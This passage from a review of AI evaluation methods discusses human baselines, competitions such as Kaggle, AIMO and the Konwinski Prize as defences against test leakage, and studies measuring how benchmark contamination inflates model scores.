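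All three reports came out before the standard, so the comparison describes existing practice rather than failures to comply. The judgments are partly subjective, and all three authors had helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

### Objections to human baselines

Expert baselines can be very expensive. The 24 experts in TasteVal would have cost about $219,000 at one run each. The fees for ABC-Bench were only about $7,000, but its human scores are harder to interpret. Cost is a good reason not to demand a new expert study for every model, but a weaker reason to have no baseline at all, because evaluators can reuse one as long as the test stays secret and the conditions remain relevant. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, compared 20 models with the same experts.

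A harder objection is that people and models may need different conditions to do their best. Burnell and colleagues want both to have the same instructions, answer format and tools, while Liu and colleagues recommend letting experts work in their usual way. The right choice depends on the claim being tested. A test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if either side can use the internet, so both should have the same limits on tools. To test whether a model can replace an expert, each side should have the tools it would normally use. Many experts now use AI, so a baseline without it only compares the model with experts working without AI.

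Some tasks have no sensible human score for models to beat. Kawarada and colleagues collected seven human decisions on each business dilemma about whether to follow a company rule, break it or refer the matter to a superior. Agreement was only 0.11, little better than chance, so they didn't treat the majority choice as correct and instead compared the overall pattern of choices. The prospect of a personal reward raised the share of people's decisions that broke the rule from 11% to 20%. GPT-5 and two other models hardly ever broke the rule under the same pressure, and matching the human pattern more closely would not make them better employees.

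STREAM lets a developer omit the human baseline if it would be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or if it would give readers little information, for example because the task is trivial for people or because earlier models already far outperform experts. The developer must then explain the omission and provide another point of comparison. For example, a panel of experts can agree in advance on which scores would be worrying. Developers of less advanced models can instead show that a more capable model scores higher. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the second option could hide a growing danger, because the models used for comparison keep improving too.

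## Competitions as a defence against leaked tests

Evaluators can reuse a human baseline only while the test stays secret. Sculley and colleagues think no published test of generative AI stays secret, and that AI competitions are the best replacement. They define a competition as a task with an objective scoring rule that many independent teams attempt in parallel before a deadline.

### The argument for competitions

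In classical machine learning, researchers draw training and test examples from the same source, and a model generalizes if it does well on the test examples, however similar they are to the training examples. Sculley and colleagues want to hold generative models to a higher standard, closer to how people judge human intelligence, by requiring them to do well on tasks that are entirely new to them. They leave open how different a task must be to count as new.

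By this standard, leakage is the main danger, because if a model has been exposed to a task before, its result doesn't show whether it could have solved the task unaided. Sculley and colleagues therefore propose a rule of thumb: a test has leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By this rule, every published benchmark has leaked. But publication also lets other researchers repeat a test, so evaluators have to choose between reproducibility and robustness (results that leaks can't distort). Sculley and colleagues choose robustness and want the field to repeat the procedure instead of the questions. Competitions supply a steady stream of new tasks, and since the teams all work at the same time, each task is new to every system that attempts it.

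The first step of the argument, the novelty standard, is the weakest. A company that wants a model to sort invoices needs a test with typical invoices, and it loses nothing if the model was trained on millions of similar ones. Novelty matters more for claims about reasoning. But the company would still want its own test invoices kept out of the training data, so leakage is a concern even for a reader who rejects that standard.

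Public tests have been more reliable in the past than the argument suggests. Thousands of papers reused ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, yet the ranking of models hardly changed when Recht and colleagues tested them on new images in 2019. Sculley and colleagues report that this finding surprised them. But ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training images, while language models learn from much of the public internet, where tests and their answers also end up.

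### How answers leak

Contamination is only one kind of leak, and Kaggle's organizers have seen many others. One contest asked teams to find signs of extraterrestrial technology in radio-telescope data. The organizers had processed the files in order of their labels and had not reset the timestamps, so competitors could predict a file's label from its timestamp. A subtler leak came from the artificial "alien" signals that the organizers had added to real recordings. They had matched the signals' mean and standard deviation to the background, but the code that made the signals used 16-bit numbers, while the background used 32-bit ones. This left tiny differences in both statistics, which were enough to pick out the artificial signals.

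Another contest asked teams to rank the running times of AI models in five datasets. The organizers shuffled two of the datasets with the same random seed, the number that determines the order a shuffling program produces. Teams found they could improve their scores by applying the order of one dataset to the other.

All these leaks happened in competitions, so the format does not prevent them. Sculley and colleagues reply that with thousands of teams looking, someone soon finds a leak and shares it. That is plausible, but a team that finds a leak can also gain an advantage by keeping quiet. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper with a graph and summary statistics of the test data, and used it to help their entries.

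### Keeping the answers out of reach

Competitions have a better defence against contamination. On Kaggle, teams can submit code instead of answers, and the platform runs it on hidden data on machines without network access, so nobody outside sees the questions during the contest. Hidden questions could still have been in a model's training data, so the safest contests use test data that did not exist when the teams built their systems.

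In CAFA 5, a contest on predicting what proteins do, 1,625 teams made predictions for proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet determined. Months later, the organisers scored the predictions against newly published findings, so no model could have memorised the answers. However, the proteins that laboratories happened to study in those months are not a random sample.

For the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems at the level of national olympiads. This makes a leak very unlikely, as long as the problems are not close variants of old ones.

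After the Konwinski Prize's submission deadline, the organizers freeze the submitted systems for three months and then test them on coding problems collected in the meantime. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90% on this contamination-free version of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in public code. Konwinski (2024), in *konwinski prize*, wrote that one aim was to "measure how AI coders perform when they can't cheat". The first round drew 616 teams, according to Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*.

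### What fifty problems can settle

A test can be free of leaks and still be too small. A team from NVIDIA won the second AIMO contest with 34 right answers out of 50, as NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports. The Wilson interval for this score runs from 54% to 79%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) lists the best scores in all three contests:

| Contest | Best score | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| AIMO 1 (2024) | 29 of 50 | 44% to 71% |
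| AIMO 2 (2025) | 34 of 50 | 54% to 79% |
| AIMO 3 (2026), top leaderboard score in March | 46 of 50 | 81% to 97% |

Each contest had new problems, so the scores are comparable only if the problem sets were equally hard. Even if they were, the 10-point rise from the first contest to the second would be within the 19-point margin of error. The rise to 46 is too large to be sampling error, but it may reflect a difference in difficulty.

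Ranking teams within a contest is easier because they all answer the same problems, but a narrow win is still weak evidence that the winner is better. Even if the runner-up solved nothing that the winner missed, the winner would need a lead of six problems for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the two teams were equally good, the chance that all six of those problems would favor the same team is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five problems, the chance is about 6%.

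The winner of a large contest also tends to be lucky. If 1,000 equally good teams each had an independent 60% chance of solving each of 50 problems, the expected score would be 30, but the best team would typically get 40 or 41. Real teams often build on the same models and fail on the same problems, which makes the effect smaller, but a winner's score will usually still be somewhat higher than the same system would get on another 50 problems.

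The best evidence against this worry comes from Kaggle's two leaderboards. During a contest, teams see their scores on one part of the test data (the public leaderboard), and the final ranking uses another part (the private leaderboard). If results were mostly luck, the two rankings would disagree. Sculley and colleagues cite Roelofs and colleagues (2019), who found that the public ranking predicted the private one remarkably well. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), an analysis for a Kaggle hackathon, found that public and private scores differed by only 5–10% on average.

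Some teams' public and private rankings differed widely. In a contest on forecasting Walmart's sales, many top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because they expected sales to rise in June, as in earlier years. Sales did not rise, and these teams ranked poorly on the private data. NVIDIA's team had stopped improving on the public problems in the last days of AIMO 2, then jumped to first place on the private ones. The two rankings can differ on the top ten even when they agree well across thousands of teams. A 50-problem contest is therefore better at identifying a group of strong systems than at picking the best one.

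### How much contamination raises a score

The best entry in the first round of the Konwinski Prize scored 7.5%, while the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 75%, according to *AI Coding Challenge Results*. The two scores came from different systems, so the gap does not isolate the effect of contamination. In *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, Konwinski explains that the contest runs offline with limited computing power, which favors smaller and open models, and that the big laboratories' largest models would have scored differently. Konwinski also did not know how much of the gap was due to contamination and how much to the difficulty of the new issues.

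There is direct evidence that SWE-bench Verified has leaked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, trying different prompts over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible, for example because the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention. If memory explains all 31, they added about 6 points to its score on the 500 tasks. Memory may have helped on ordinary tasks too, but 6 points is far less than the 67-point gap between the two contests' top scores.

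Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and the test set contains 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

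The gain came entirely from memorisation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none of them. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, and raising this randomness from zero to a common setting cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Further training on fresh text also reduced the gain.

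In light of these results, a rule that one exposure invalidates a test looks too strict. In the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, a far greater share than any benchmark is likely to have in a commercial model. But even one copy made the correct solutions more predictable to nearly all the models than the researchers estimate unlimited training on clean text would have. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies, and commercial models are thousands of times larger than those tested. The tested models could not do the mathematics, so the experiment cannot show how much a partly remembered solution helps a model that can do it.

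### When a contest is over

Competitions also become leaked tests once they end. Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues tried had detailed knowledge of the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets. Kaggle's openness, which they praise, is part of the reason. Kaggle encourages teams to share code and discuss their methods, and its featured contests had a median of 1,400 forum messages in one year. This spreads knowledge among people but also gives later models the solutions to learn from.

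Researchers still use old contests as benchmarks. In *AGENTGA*, Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) tested a system of AI agents on 16 past Kaggle contests, and on average it ranked above 71% of the teams on the original leaderboards. They concede that the underlying model may have seen task descriptions, discussions of leaks or even complete solutions in training, and that they did not measure the effect. The human teams had no finished solutions to learn from, so the 71% is weak evidence that the system would beat the same share of teams in a new contest.

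An old contest may be a safer test if its solutions stayed private. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI coding model the instructions from a 2016 statistics contest whose entrants never published their code. Three of the model's 20 programs failed to run, and none of the others matched the best human entries. None used the family of methods that has consistently done well on this type of task, which at least suggests the model was not copying a winner.

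### Which systems a contest leaves out

Kaggle can run a model offline only if a team hands over the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Developers of the strongest closed models don't share theirs, so offline contests usually leave out the systems people most want to compare.

First Proof (2026), a test of AI on research mathematics, shows how large the gap can be between the closed models that an offline contest excludes and the open-weight models it can admit. In October 2026, its organizers gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The best system, which combined several closed models, solved nine. The only system that an offline contest could have admitted was built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, and solved none. The Wilson intervals for the two success rates are 60% to 98% and 0% to 28%, so ten problems were enough to separate these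 two systems.

First Proof's organizers limited leakage without running anything offline. According to *Third Batch* (2026), they sent the problems to the models over the internet, allowed one attempt per question, and published everything after grading. By Sculley and colleagues' rule, the problems leaked as soon as the first model received them, but that does little harm if the testing takes a few days and nobody reuses the problems. First Proof also had about 30 experts grade the proofs, whereas competitions as Sculley and colleagues define them need an objective scoring rule.

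Contests also rank whole systems, so a result alone does not show how much of a win came from the model. The system that solved nine problems relied partly on GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven on its own. The full system cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone. In AIMO 1, the winning system generated 48 answers to each problem and chose by majority vote. By 2026, an off-the-shelf model scored 42 out of 50 with a majority vote over eight answers. Still, a buyer may well want to know which complete system works best.

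Sculley and colleagues have an interest in the proposal beyond working for a Google subsidiary, because some of them helped run contests that they present as models for the field. Their reference list names Sculley, Holbrook and Howard among the creators of AIMO 2, and Reade and Howard among those of CAFA 5. Their involvement is a reason to want independent evidence for claims that rest on Kaggle's own experience, though it doesn't make the designs less sound.

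They make one such claim in answering the objection that deadlines shut out good late entries. They write that whenever they combined the submissions to a contest, the result was little or no better than the top solutions, and they conclude that contests extract nearly all the signal in the data. They give no figures. Even if the result is correct, it shows only that the submitted solutions had little to add to one another, and a new idea six months later might still improve on them.

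They also consider whether the new benchmarks that appear almost daily could supply enough fresh tasks. They answer that each benchmark loses its value once published, and that only a competition's time limit ensures that the task is new to everyone. This argument is convincing for models released after a benchmark, but less so for models whose training ended before it appeared, because an evaluator could test those immediately and get much the same protection.

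### Private tests and reports of overlap

The main alternative to competitions is to keep a test private and reuse it, as with FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were written by experts. Evaluators can then compare models on the same questions over several years, which they cannot do with AIMO's yearly problem sets. But testing a closed model means sending it the questions, so evaluators must trust its developer not to keep them. Outsiders also cannot check the results. Google publishes half of its FACTS Grounding benchmark and keeps the other half private. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen those questions.

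Competitions can also use private tests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a contest in which AI agents must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar video games. Agents are scored on a hidden set of games, and prizes go to open-source solutions.

Other benchmarks keep replacing their questions. LiveBench adds new ones every week from sources such as recent news and research papers, and withholds the latest. Sculley and colleagues object that this material has already been online, and that frequent changes to a test can shift its difficulty. On LM Arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers, so it constantly gets new questions. Sculley and colleagues consider this a strong step, but doubt that an anonymous crowd can match the rigor of test cases written by specialists. Voting also works poorly for some tasks, such as those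 where an expert needs days to check the answer.

*Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang et al., 2025), from the same ICML track, proposes a remedy that needs no new tests, in which developers disclose how much of a public test appears in their training data. This would help readers interpret scores on existing benchmarks, including those of closed models that cannot enter offline contests. Schaeffer and colleagues' results support disclosing the amount of overlap, because 10 copies and 100 copies had very different effects.

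The proposal depends on developers' honesty and on a search that finds more than exact copies. For example, in the SWE-bench Verified task with the unmentioned parameter, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. That information was in the software's public release notes, so searching the training data for the benchmark's own text could have missed it.
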